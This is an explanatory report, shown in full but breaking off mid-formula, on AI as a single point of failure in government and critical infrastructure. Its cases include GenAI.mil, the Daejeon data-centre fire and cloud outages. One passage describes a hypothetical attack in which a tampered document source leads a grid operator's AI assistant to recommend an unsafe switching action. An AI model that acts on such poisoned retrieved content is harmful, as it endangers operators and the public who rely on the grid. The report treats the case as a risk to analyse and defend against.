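# AI as a Single Point of Failure in Government and Critical Infrastructure

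## What makes an AI system a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops everything that depends on it, such as the only power line to a hospital with no generator. The term has entered discussions of artificial intelligence because governments, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure have started to hand parts of their work to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that serve as the base for many different applications. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, health care, payments, communications and defence. Few companies can afford to build the leading foundation models, and the models run on specialised chips in data centres. A tax office, a hospital and a bank that have never dealt with one another may therefore depend on the same model, company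 or data centre.

A single point of failure can be a supplier as well as a machine. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency responsible for the country's main public health insurance, defines the term in *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025) as any hardware, software, vendor or service whose disruption or compromise could disrupt critical operations. Its example is Change Healthcare, the largest processor of medical claims in the United States. In February 2024 a ransomware group broke into the company through a remote-access server that lacked multi-factor authentication. Hospitals reported losing more than $1 million a day in revenue and had to improvise manual workarounds, even though the fault lay with a supplier and their own computers may have been working normally.

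Whether a system is a single point of failure also depends on how the organization using it is set up. If two offices use the same model but only one still has staff who can do the work by hand, the model is a single point of failure only for the other office.

### Three ways to fail

An AI service is unavailable when a request returns an error or no response. Users notice within seconds, and engineers can usually find and repair the fault.

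Withdrawal of a model can look much like an outage to the user, but all the machines still work. The user is no longer allowed to use the model because the provider has retired it or ended the contract, or because a government has ordered the provider to stop supplying it. Engineers cannot reverse these decisions, so there is no repair time to estimate.

A service can also keep running and give wrong answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that it classified, the request completed without an error but the output was bad. Most of these cases were drops in the quality of answers. In the rest, content filters let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests. Faulty chips were one possible cause and could turn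 answers into gibberish. Plausible errors are harder to spot than gibberish, and a wrong figure in a benefits decision may go unnoticed for months.

The same study gives some idea of how hard such failures are to catch. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of that gap is probably because the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and the data end in early 2024, so monitoring may have improved since. But Chen and colleagues also point out that users are often the ones who find bad output, and this seems less likely to change as the services mature, because a monitor that counts error messages will miss bad output that doesn't trigger one.

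The distinction between these failures matters because a remedy for one may not work against another. A second data centre running the same model keeps the service up through a power cut, but it doesn't help a user whose access the provider has ended, and it will give the same bad answers as the first if the model itself is at fault.

### The path of one request

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office asks an AI assistant to summarise a claimant's file. The request crosses the office network and the internet, and an identity service checks the caseworker's login and the software's credentials. Small faults at this stage can make the request fail. For example, Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a service whose calls were failing because an application's secret keys had expired.

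The next part is the application, the program the office bought. It fetches the file, adds instructions and sends the combined text to the model's provider through a programming interface.

The serving software sits behind that interface. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), all engineers at Microsoft, describe how it works there in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. A gateway receives the request, and a load balancer sends it to machines that are healthy and have spare capacity. An inference engine then runs the model ("inference" means running a trained model to get answers). To do this, the engine must load the model weights, the file of learned numbers that defines the model, onto graphics processors, the specialised chips that do the calculation.

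Those chips sit in a cloud region, a provider's cluster of data centres in one area. Providers divide a region into availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network. A power failure stops the chips at once, and a cooling failure forces them to shut down before they overheat.

The answer returns through the same layers and can be lost on the way. Ranganathan and colleagues report that the machines completed some long requests only after the front end had stopped waiting, so the user saw a timeout error.

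A fuller inventory in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), also includes training data, fine-tuning files, the document collections an assistant retrieves from, software libraries and update channels. The survey notes that a compromise anywhere in this stack can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same fault.

Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 by where they began. About 60% began in the inference engine, and roughly seven in ten of those were timeouts or exhausted resources. Infrastructure accounted for about 20%, mostly faulty machines and misconfigured deployments. Another 16% came from model configuration, and 4% from operations such as alerting and rolling out updates. Power and cooling do not appear in the breakdown, but three months at one company is a short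 window for observing rare events.

The study also contains a serious counterpoint to the worry about single points of failure. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, meaning one of the addresses through which the provider offers a model. However, the study covers only incidents of grades 2 and 2.5 on Microsoft's scale, which runs from 0 (most critical) to 4. It therefore excludes outages graded 0 or 1, where one would expect to find the widest ones. An incident confined to one endpoint can also still disrupt the whole service for an office whose only assistant runs through that endpoint.

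### Why inference matters sooner than training

Engineers distinguish between hard and soft dependencies. *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, defines a hard dependency as something a system cannot function without, and a soft dependency as something whose loss users may not notice or can tolerate for a while.

For the caseworker, inference is a hard dependency and training is a soft one. Once training has produced the model's weights, the machines that trained it can shut down without affecting its answers. A training outage affects the office only later, when it has to wait for a better model or for a correction that requires retraining. An inference outage stops the answers immediately because nobody can compute and store answers to questions that aren't yet known, which makes inference more like electricity than fuel.

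### The arithmetic of a chain

Availability is the share of time in which a system "performs its agreed function successfully when required", in the wording of AWS's *Availability*. If a service needs every one of its layers, its availability is the product of theirs:

$$A = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_n$$

A service that depends on five layers, each working 99.9% of the time, works about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). It is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although no single layer is down for more than nine. The path described above has seven layers, counting network and login as one and power and cooling as another.

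| Layers in the chain | Each at 99.9%: availability | Downtime a year | Each at 99.99%: availability | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 99.99% | 0.9 hours |
| 3 | 99.7% | 26 hours | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 5 | 99.5% | 44 hours | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |
| 7 | 99.3% | 61 hours | 99.93% | 6.1 hours |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any real service. One unreliable layer can also cause more downtime than several reliable ones combined. If four of the five layers stay at 99.9% availability and the fifth drops to 99%, yearly downtime rises from 44 hours to about 122.

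The product rule assumes that the layers fail independently, which is a fairly harmless assumption for a chain. If all five layers always failed at the same time, the service would be down for under nine hours a year. If no two ever failed together, it would be down for 43.8 hours, almost exactly what the product gives. So for fixed figures per layer, independence is close to the worst case. Shared causes of failure matter more elsewhere, above all for backups, which help only if they survive whatever stopped the main system. A more practical weakness is the 99.9% figure, since such figures are often design goals rather than records of past performance.

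The result also hides how the downtime is spread over the year. AWS suggests estimating a component's availability from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to recover (MTTR):

$$A = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{MTTR}}$$

Multiply both times by a hundred and the answer does not change. An availability of 99.5% can therefore mean a little over seven minutes of downtime every day, or one outage of nearly two days. A benefits office would hardly notice the former, and might miss a payment run because of the latter. Long repairs do happen: in April 2025 a quarter of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and in May more than about 49. (Many of these will have been slowdowns or partial faults rather than complete outages.)

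Availability figures also tend to miss two of the three kinds of failure. By the strict definition, a wrong answer is downtime because the service has not performed its function. But counting requests is often easier, and Ranganathan and colleagues calculate the share of valid requests that succeed, excluding client-side problems. A wrong answer that arrives without an error message would normally count as a success. A request from a customer whose access the provider has ended would probably count as a client-side problem and be excluded. A provider could thus report 99.99% availability for a year in which some of its users had no service.

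### Shared causes and cascades

When many organisations depend on AI, rather than just one office, they can all get into trouble together in two ways.

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a weakness or a supplier. For example, two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket both stop in a power cut, though neither affects the other. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, when a train runs late, the next train also leaves late if it needs the same driver.

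*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of routes to catastrophe, makes the same distinction. It adds that the two can occur together, but that failures happening at the same time are not by themselves evidence of a cascade. Hurricane Sandy produced both when it hit New York in 2012. The storm disrupted air, road and rail travel at once. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work.

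Common causes and cascades affect expected losses differently. Suppose ten offices each lose 44 hours a year to AI outages. Together they lose 440 office-hours, whether they use ten separate services or share one. With separate services, the outages fall at scattered times, and a working office can often take urgent cases from one that is down. With a shared service, all ten stop during the same 44 hours. A common cause therefore leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the bad days much worse. A cascade can also raise the average, because one office's stoppage adds to the losses of the next. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses add up whether or not the failures are independent, but that interactions between systems may change the losses being added.

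AI can contribute to a cascading failure without going offline. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant to help diagnose faults. Someone tampers with a document source the assistant uses, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts the recommendation, and the strain spreads to neighbouring parts of the grid.

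### How the International AI Safety Report puts the risk

The best-known statement of this concern comes from a series of reports that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and their emphasis has changed over time. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gave the example of attackers flooding a widely used AI service with traffic, making it unavailable and disrupting public infrastructure that relies on it. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that little research existed on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

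In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put more weight on faults in the models themselves. A small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields. They argue that a fault in one model can reach every application that uses it, and so cause harm in several sectors at once. They add that even models from different developers may share weaknesses. Developers and regulators also struggle to see everything that a given model supports, and repairs after deployment disrupt the services that use it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that firms can neither see such a shared dependency from their own position nor remove it with their own controls.

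Bengio and colleagues write of faults that "propagate", but most of what they describe is common-cause failure in the terms used above. The applications fail together because they all rest on the same model, not because one brings down another. This structural argument shows that a simultaneous failure across sectors is possible, but the passage gives no example of one. It seems right to take the mechanism seriously while treating its likelihood as unknown.

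How bad such a failure would be is a separate question. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that widespread infrastructure failure would not by itself establish an existential outcome, by which they mean human extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Anyone who claims such an outcome must also explain why safeguards and recovery would fail. In less extreme cases, the consequences depend on which functions stop, for how long, and what alternatives remain. They assign no probabilities, so their analysis can't be used to estimate how likely a bad outage is, but it can be used to work out what to ask about a particular one. Losing the caseworker's assistant for an afternoon would delay some letters, but people may die if the same model is down for that afternoon in an ambulance control room that has no other way to sort its calls.

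## How far do governments and essential services already depend on AI?

User numbers and contract values show how widely an organisation has adopted AI, but not how much its work depends on it. A better test is to consider, for each task, whether the work would continue as before, slow down, continue only in part, or stop if the AI became unavailable.

When an AI assistant that summarises claimants' files becomes unavailable, the effect on a caseworker depends on how her office has organised its work around it, even if the model is the same. If she reads every file anyway and uses the summaries only as a check, she loses little. If she relies on the summaries, she has to go back to reading whole files, and claims take longer. If the office has cut staff or taken on more claims since the assistant arrived, she and her colleagues may manage only the urgent ones. If the office's software requires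 an AI summary with each decision, decisions stop.

The effect of losing an AI tool also depends on how long the outage lasts. A task that only slows down during an afternoon's outage builds up a backlog over a month, and the office may then have to drop part of it. Judging where a real deployment falls on this scale also takes some inference, because organisations more readily publish what a tool does for them than what they would do without it.

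### GenAI.mil

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, gives its staff commercial AI tools through a portal called GenAI.mil. The portal opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025). About three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use it for sensitive but unclassified material.

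GenAI.mil's published user figures don't all measure the same thing. The War Department, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, announced a million unique users after two months. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave the number as 1.5 million. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes these as daily users, but DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) does not. Later that month the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), wrote that 1.6 million people "have used" the portal, so Michael's figure was probably a count of everyone who had ever tried it.

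The latest figure is a stronger sign of regular use. GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer, as reported by Graham (2026). If that is right, more than half of a workforce of about 3.5 million now uses the portal in a given week.

Most people were not using the War Department's AI portal much, at least in the spring. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a department release from May, reported "tens of millions of prompts" from 1.3 million people in five months. Even 90 million would be only about 70 per person. Early users liked the portal for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Staff did all of these things by hand before December 2025, so most of this work would continue without the AI, but more slowly.

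The time savings that officials advertise give a rough idea of how much an AI outage would slow work. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts Michael's description of an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut a cyber task at the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. These claims come from people promoting the tools. If they are accurate, and the cyber team fills the time it has saved with more of the same work, then without the agent it could finish only about 15% of its new workload in the same hours, leaving the rest undone.

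Staff cuts have the same effect. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the department's research directorate, said in April that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) also reports his account of a team that owed Congress a report but lacked the staff to write it. He told the team to use GenAI.mil and do its best, and about a week later the team told him it was the best report it had written in five years. He did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot check its quality. Still, a team in that position would struggle to go back to writing reports without AI, because some of the people who did that work have left.

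### How many agents, and of what kind?

On 10 March 2026, Google added Agent Designer to Gemini on GenAI.mil (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Staff describe a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent, an AI program that carries out the task in several steps instead of just answering a question. In mid-April, a Pentagon official said staff had built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*). In September, however, another official with access to GenAI.mil said, "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

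Both statements can be true, because the two officials probably meant different things by "agent". The second was comparing GenAI.mil with a commercial AI service used at home, and complained that the portal had no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox, which suggests that the official meant software that acts across other programs. The War Department's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised more modest tools, custom assistants inside Gemini that draft after-action reports or turn images into memos. The second official's office may also have lacked the tool, but the announcement offered it to all three million personnel, and in July a department task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

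The total number of agents is less certain. The department's release in May and CDAO's in June both put it at "hundreds of thousands", but on 30 June the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put it at more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The larger figure may count a shared agent once for each team that uses it, or someone may have confused agents with sessions. The April figure of 103,000 is more trustworthy because it came with a date and usage data.

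The usage data also suggest that few of these agents mattered much at the time. Staff were running about 180,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per agent, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. Breaking Defense reports that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week, so many of the others must have hardly been used, and work would continue as before without them.

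### Maven Smart System

The military depends more deeply on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to help commanders find and select targets. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record" in 2026. This gives it a lasting place in the department's budget, and the aim is to build it into command systems across the forces. The paper also reports that US forces used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran.

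Armies chose targets long before Maven existed, so losing it would not stop a campaign. But a staff that plans at the software's speed could not keep that pace with paper maps and telephone calls. It could probably do only part of its work, and the commander would have to decide which part during the fighting.

The answer also depends on whether the platform or the model inside it fails. Michael told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier, after the department's break with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. He said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of that dispute. Maven's users can evidently do without a particular model if they have time to switch, but the platform stayed in place, so the switch does not show how they would manage without Maven.

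### Civilian agencies, banks and power grids

Many civilian uses are less dramatic. ARI lists several in US federal agencies and in the private companies that run critical infrastructure, and Rogelberg adds a system that the Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing. The placements in the table are judgements based on what each tool does and on the assumption that the organisation still has people who can do the work.

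| Use of AI | If the AI stopped | Likely effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting flight delays (Department of Transportation) | Aircraft still fly, with poorer forecasts | Goes on as before |
| Reviewing drug applications (Food and Drug Administration) | Reviewers read more of each application themselves | Goes on more slowly |
| Setting security levels for new inmates (Bureau of Prisons, in development) | Staff assess each inmate by hand | Goes on more slowly |
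| Writing software (many sectors) | Programmers write more of the code, and existing programs keep running | Goes on more slowly |
| Predicting faults in grid equipment (energy companies) | Power still flows, but engineers find worn parts later | Goes on as before at first |
| Detecting payment fraud (banks) | Banks use cruder checks, or hold back some payments | Goes on only in part |

Fraud detection is the deepest dependence in the table because no bank could employ enough people to check every card payment. It is also one of the oldest. A 2024 US Treasury report, cited by ARI, found that financial institutions had relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade. Systems that old predate today's foundation models, so an outage at a large AI developer would not necessarily affect them. The newer uses that the Treasury identified in finance, cybersecurity and writing code are more likely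 to depend on the same few models that everyone else uses.

The energy sector may be moving toward dependence on AI. Grid companies have long used machine learning on data from sensors, meters and power plants, and according to a 2024 Department of Energy report that ARI cites, generative AI extends this to planning, permits and grid operations. An AI outage that delayed permits would be a nuisance, but it would be much more serious in a control room that could not operate without a model. The report also warns that foundation models can give varying output unless companies take precautions.

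None of these uses clearly belongs at the deepest level of dependence, where work stops without the AI. A Pentagon system for deciding which information to classify might reach that level. In October 2026 Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot, due to begin within 180 days. If it succeeds, the tool will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Hundreds of officials now make those decisions with outdated programs and a high error rate, so there is a good case for replacing the programs. But if the new rules require officials to consult the tool before each decision, an outage would halt decisions they are still able to make.

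The four levels measure only the effect of losing the AI. A tool that an office could easily do without can still cause harm through bad output. Rogelberg cites court documents showing that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, used ChatGPT to flag diversity programmes that received federal money. The department cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system. People could have read the grant files instead, so losing ChatGPT would only have slowed the work.

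All of this evidence is American, and other governments may depend on AI more or less than the United States does.

### What drives concentration

A shared platform, by design, makes many users depend on one system. DefenseScoop reported that almost two months after GenAI.mil opened, all but one of the military services had made it their preferred AI platform. Before that, about 700,000 people across the department had used an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, which one defence official thought more capable than the first GenAI.mil tools, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. A Pentagon mandate to use the portal, reported in Collins (2026), *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, also helped adoption. Discounts may have pushed civilian agencies the same way, since Google and other technology companies agreed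 in 2025 to offer them through the government's central purchasing agency.

Joshua Marcuse gives good reasons for agencies to share AI systems in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He recommends that other agencies copy the approach: one portal for models and data, one security layer around it, and training for everybody. Government users have often had to wait for new models, but in May 2026 the department received a new version of Gemini on the same day as the public. Marcuse would also move military AI into ordinary commercial data centres, because he thinks government-only facilities cannot meet the demand for computing power and are easier to target. He works for Google, which supplies Gemini, so he has an interest in these recommendations. His argument for the portal is still strong, because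 a small agency would struggle to secure and update its own AI system as well as a large shared team could.

Security approval gives an advantage to the company that gets it first. Work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive material began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected to release it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok. Until then Google's Gemini had been the only model there, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In those almost nine months, more than a million people learned Google's tools and built agents in them. Approval may not explain the whole delay, and Google's own product went live only 54 days after the order to launch the portal. But the paperwork is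 heavy enough that the department is testing AI agents to do some of it, and large companies can handle this work more easily than small ones.

A few models are better than the rest, which narrows the choice further. Buyers who insist on the best will tend to pick from the same short list. Michael considers it a danger in itself to be stuck with a model that has fallen behind. He also says that the leader may change every month or even every week, which is his main argument for using several models. Competition on quality therefore concentrates business on a small group of models without necessarily tying customers to one of them.

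In May the department signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI to its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department said that this variety would prevent "AI vendor lock". But the eight are not interchangeable. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all run large clouds, Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, and OpenAI is best known for its models. A single AI service may depend on a model developer, a cloud and a chip supplier at once, in which case signing another of these companies does not provide a backup. Similarly, staff who want to use ChatGPT or Grok instead of Gemini still have to log in to GenAI.mil.

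### Shallow, or deeper than the records show?

On the evidence so far, most government dependence on AI looks shallow, and many people would write their own memos if the models became unavailable. In June fewer than half of the department's employees had used the tools, and Glassman doubts that all of them ever will, because many are mechanics. Those who do use AI still check much of what it produces. Army Cyber Command is building a workforce of agents for network defence and attack, and its commander said in October that a person reviews all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Outside the military, a survey that Rogelberg cites found that only 9% of workers trusted AI with complex tasks.

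But dependence can also deepen without anyone deciding that it should. The same commander said his staff decide "daily and weekly" which tasks the agents may do without a person checking. Each decision may be sensible, but together they could turn a helpful tool into one the command needs.

Closing an older system can do the same in a single day. On 26 June CDAO shut down GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moved its functions to GenAI.mil. Users got a test version at first, with the full service due later in the summer. The move probably saves money and spares staff from using two systems. It also means that a GenAI.mil outage takes down a search tool that used to run separately.

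Existing records would be unlikely to catch either change. The US government does keep an inventory of AI uses in federal agencies. It listed more than 3,600 active or planned uses last year, 70% more than the year before. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the entries over three years, while 11 small agencies had just 2% in 2025. Rogelberg, who reports their findings, calls the data on federal adoption inconsistent, so a short list may mean that an agency uses little AI or that it records little. A list of uses also doesn't show who could still do the work by hand. For privately owned infrastructure the picture is probably worse. ARI argues that because the United States does not officially recognise AI as a critical infrastructure sector, nobody has the job of mapping its assets and coordinating its protection. (ARI is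 campaigning for that recognition.)

Dependence seems shallow for most of the uses described here, with targeting and fraud detection as the main exceptions. That conclusion is less certain for GenAI.mil than it was in the spring, because weekly users have jumped and an older alternative has closed. In February the department claimed 100% uptime since launch, so by its own account it had not yet had an outage that could show which work depended on the portal.

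## How does the supply of computing power fail?

How long the computers behind an AI service stay down depends largely on why they stopped. A power cut takes effect in seconds and often ends the same day. A fire can destroy equipment overnight that takes months to replace. If chip factories shut down, users might not notice for half a year. Most of the detailed evidence concerns ordinary cloud and government computing, but AI models run in the same kinds of buildings and often use the same management software.

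### Power and cooling

Batteries keep a data centre going for the minutes that diesel generators need to start, so the chips keep running through many grid failures. Faults inside the building are harder to guard against. On 10 January 2026, one availability zone in Microsoft's West US 2 region, in Washington State, lost power. According to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*, Microsoft restored the machines in about two hours. Some customers had problems for another five and a half hours because the virtual machines (parts of a physical server that behave like separate computers) they had created or changed during the incident did not work properly. The Stack quotes a Microsoft review of an incident in the same region, possibly this one, in which an emergency power-off system activated unexpectedly and cut power to some racks.

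Cooling failures give slightly more warning than power failures, but operators may have only minutes to slow or shut down the chips in halls full of AI hardware, because these chips draw far more power per square metre than ordinary servers. Repair time depends mostly on whether the equipment has tripped or burnt out. Restarting a pump may take an hour or two, while a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

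A power failure can also disable the tools that staff need to make repairs. In Khaleej Times' *Asia’s AI ambitions face growing risks* (2026), the consultant Rayad Kamal Ayub recalls a 2022 fire at a data centre that served Kakao, a large South Korean internet company. The loss of power knocked out monitoring tools, and the information that engineers needed to restore the systems was concentrated at the failed site.

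### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government had a worse fire three years later. Its National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centres for ministries and agencies. On 26 September 2025, contractors were moving backup power batteries in a fifth-floor server room at the Daejeon centre when one exploded.

State auditors published their findings a year later. As Kim reports in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, the workers had switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected. The auditors concluded that sparks from this work started the fire. The original contractor had hired another company, which passed the job to two unlicensed firms, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). NIRS had also refused a fire inspection of its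 server rooms, including the one that later burned, on the ground that they were a security zone. It had a manual for battery fires but had not distributed it, and the only copy was on one official's computer.

Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put out the fire, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*, and NIRS asked them not to spray water on the equipment. The fire destroyed 96 systems and damaged 330 in all, Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea* reports. Many more stopped because they shared a building with the ones that burned. The government did not have a correct list of the systems out of service until two weeks after the fire, when officials corrected their first count of 647 to 709, as a later Sakshi Post report, also titled *South Korea*, recounts.

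| Date | Days after the fire began | Systems working again |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | 3 | 62 of 647 |
| 30 September | 4 | 91 of 647 (14%) |
| 12 October | 16 | 260 of 709 (37%) |
| 30 December | 95 | All 709 |

Officials first expected a full recovery in two weeks, but after four days they raised the estimate to at least four weeks. They gave priority to essential services, and 30 of the 40 in the top grade were working by 12 October. But Kim reports that at least 12 of the 58 systems the auditors list as top priority took three weeks or more. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) reports that the outage reached the postal service and the emergency call line. An industry ministry official said the ministry would have to book travel for its trade negotiators in writing.

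Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster-recovery system, and staff used seven of those in the recovery. Soon after the fire, TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups. But the auditors found that 237 of the centre's 690 backup facilities were in the same server room as the originals, and for some systems the fire destroyed both.

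G-Drive, the online storage officials used for their working files, had no backup, reportedly because it was too big. It held 858 terabytes, and the loss is permanent. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* says 125,000 officials used it. Lee gives 750,000, perhaps counting everyone entitled to an account.

NIRS estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. The auditors put it at 351.1 billion, nearly six times as much, because they included the cost to society. The government now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two sites so that it can restore them within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

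An AI model would be easier to restore than G-Drive in one respect, because the developer can copy its weights to many sites and using the model doesn't change them. But the documents an office's assistant searches and the records of its past cases exist only where somebody has stored them, and losing those would be much like losing G-Drive. Hardware is a bigger problem for AI. South Korea could move its destroyed systems to a government cloud in Daegu that ran on ordinary servers, but specialised AI chips are harder to replace at short notice, whether a fire or a military strike has destroyed them.

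### How an address fault spread through AWS

A fault in the software that manages a cloud can stop far more machines than a fire can, without damaging them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a fault in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025.

AWS's customers and many of its own services use a database called DynamoDB. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS updates the list of addresses automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list, which AWS calls a plan, and another, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in three availability zones, so that losing one zone does not stop the updates.

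AWS had installed several Enactors for reliability, but that night a conflict between two of them caused the failure. One was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, minutes or hours later (AWS does not say which), the other had applied a much newer one. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the other Enactor then deleted while clearing out old plans. The deletion left DynamoDB's name with no address and the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

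New connections to the database began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but most of the outage came after that.

During those two and a half hours, the software that manages AWS's virtual machines had been unable to reach DynamoDB. It holds a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew that lease every few minutes, and many leases had run out. Virtual machines already running carried on normally. But the software does not start new ones on a server without a lease, so customers who asked for more got an "insufficient capacity" error even though AWS had the servers.

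When the database came back, the software tried to renew the leases on a very large number of servers. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart the management software, and by 5:28 it had all its leases back. New machines could start again, but a backlog in another system left many of them without a working network connection until 10:36.

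Because of the backlog, automatic health checks were testing machines that were only half connected, which passed one moment and failed the next. The checks put so much load on their own system that it slowed down too, and automatic failover began taking working capacity out of service. Engineers switched it off at 9:36. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began, and the original fault accounts for less than a fifth of that time.

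A model already loaded on running machines could have kept answering requests throughout the outage, provided that nothing else involved in handling them needed DynamoDB. But a service that had to add machines to meet demand during the American working day could not have done so for most of the morning.

The outage also affected customers in other regions. Some could not log in to AWS's management console, and for about an hour and a half a data service called Redshift rejected certain logins in every region because it checked them in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account data then returned invalid answers, which locked legitimate customers out. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that system only if it failed to respond.

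### How Microsoft's servers overloaded one another

The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 began with a bug that had done no harm for months. It was in a fix that Microsoft had started installing in July on the gateway servers that handle requests to Microsoft 365, its email and office software. Under certain traffic, parts of the gateway software waited for one another until the server stopped responding. According to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage*, the company's load tests had missed the bug because they used different traffic and mostly older, less powerful machines, on which it was milder.

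El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* recounts that at 01:07 UTC on 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to gateways that also carried its email service, Exchange Online. About 14% of the servers in those gateways were already out of service. Microsoft could normally have absorbed either the extra traffic or the loss of servers. But about 15 hours later American traffic reached its daily peak, and servers began to stop responding.

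Traffic-management software then sent the requests from hung servers to healthy ones. This normally hides a fault from users. Here the healthy servers had the same bug, and the extra traffic made them more likely to trigger it. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna describes "a cascading failure from server to server" as the same load fell on fewer machines. If the total traffic stays the same and a share $f$ of the servers is out, each remaining server carries

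$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

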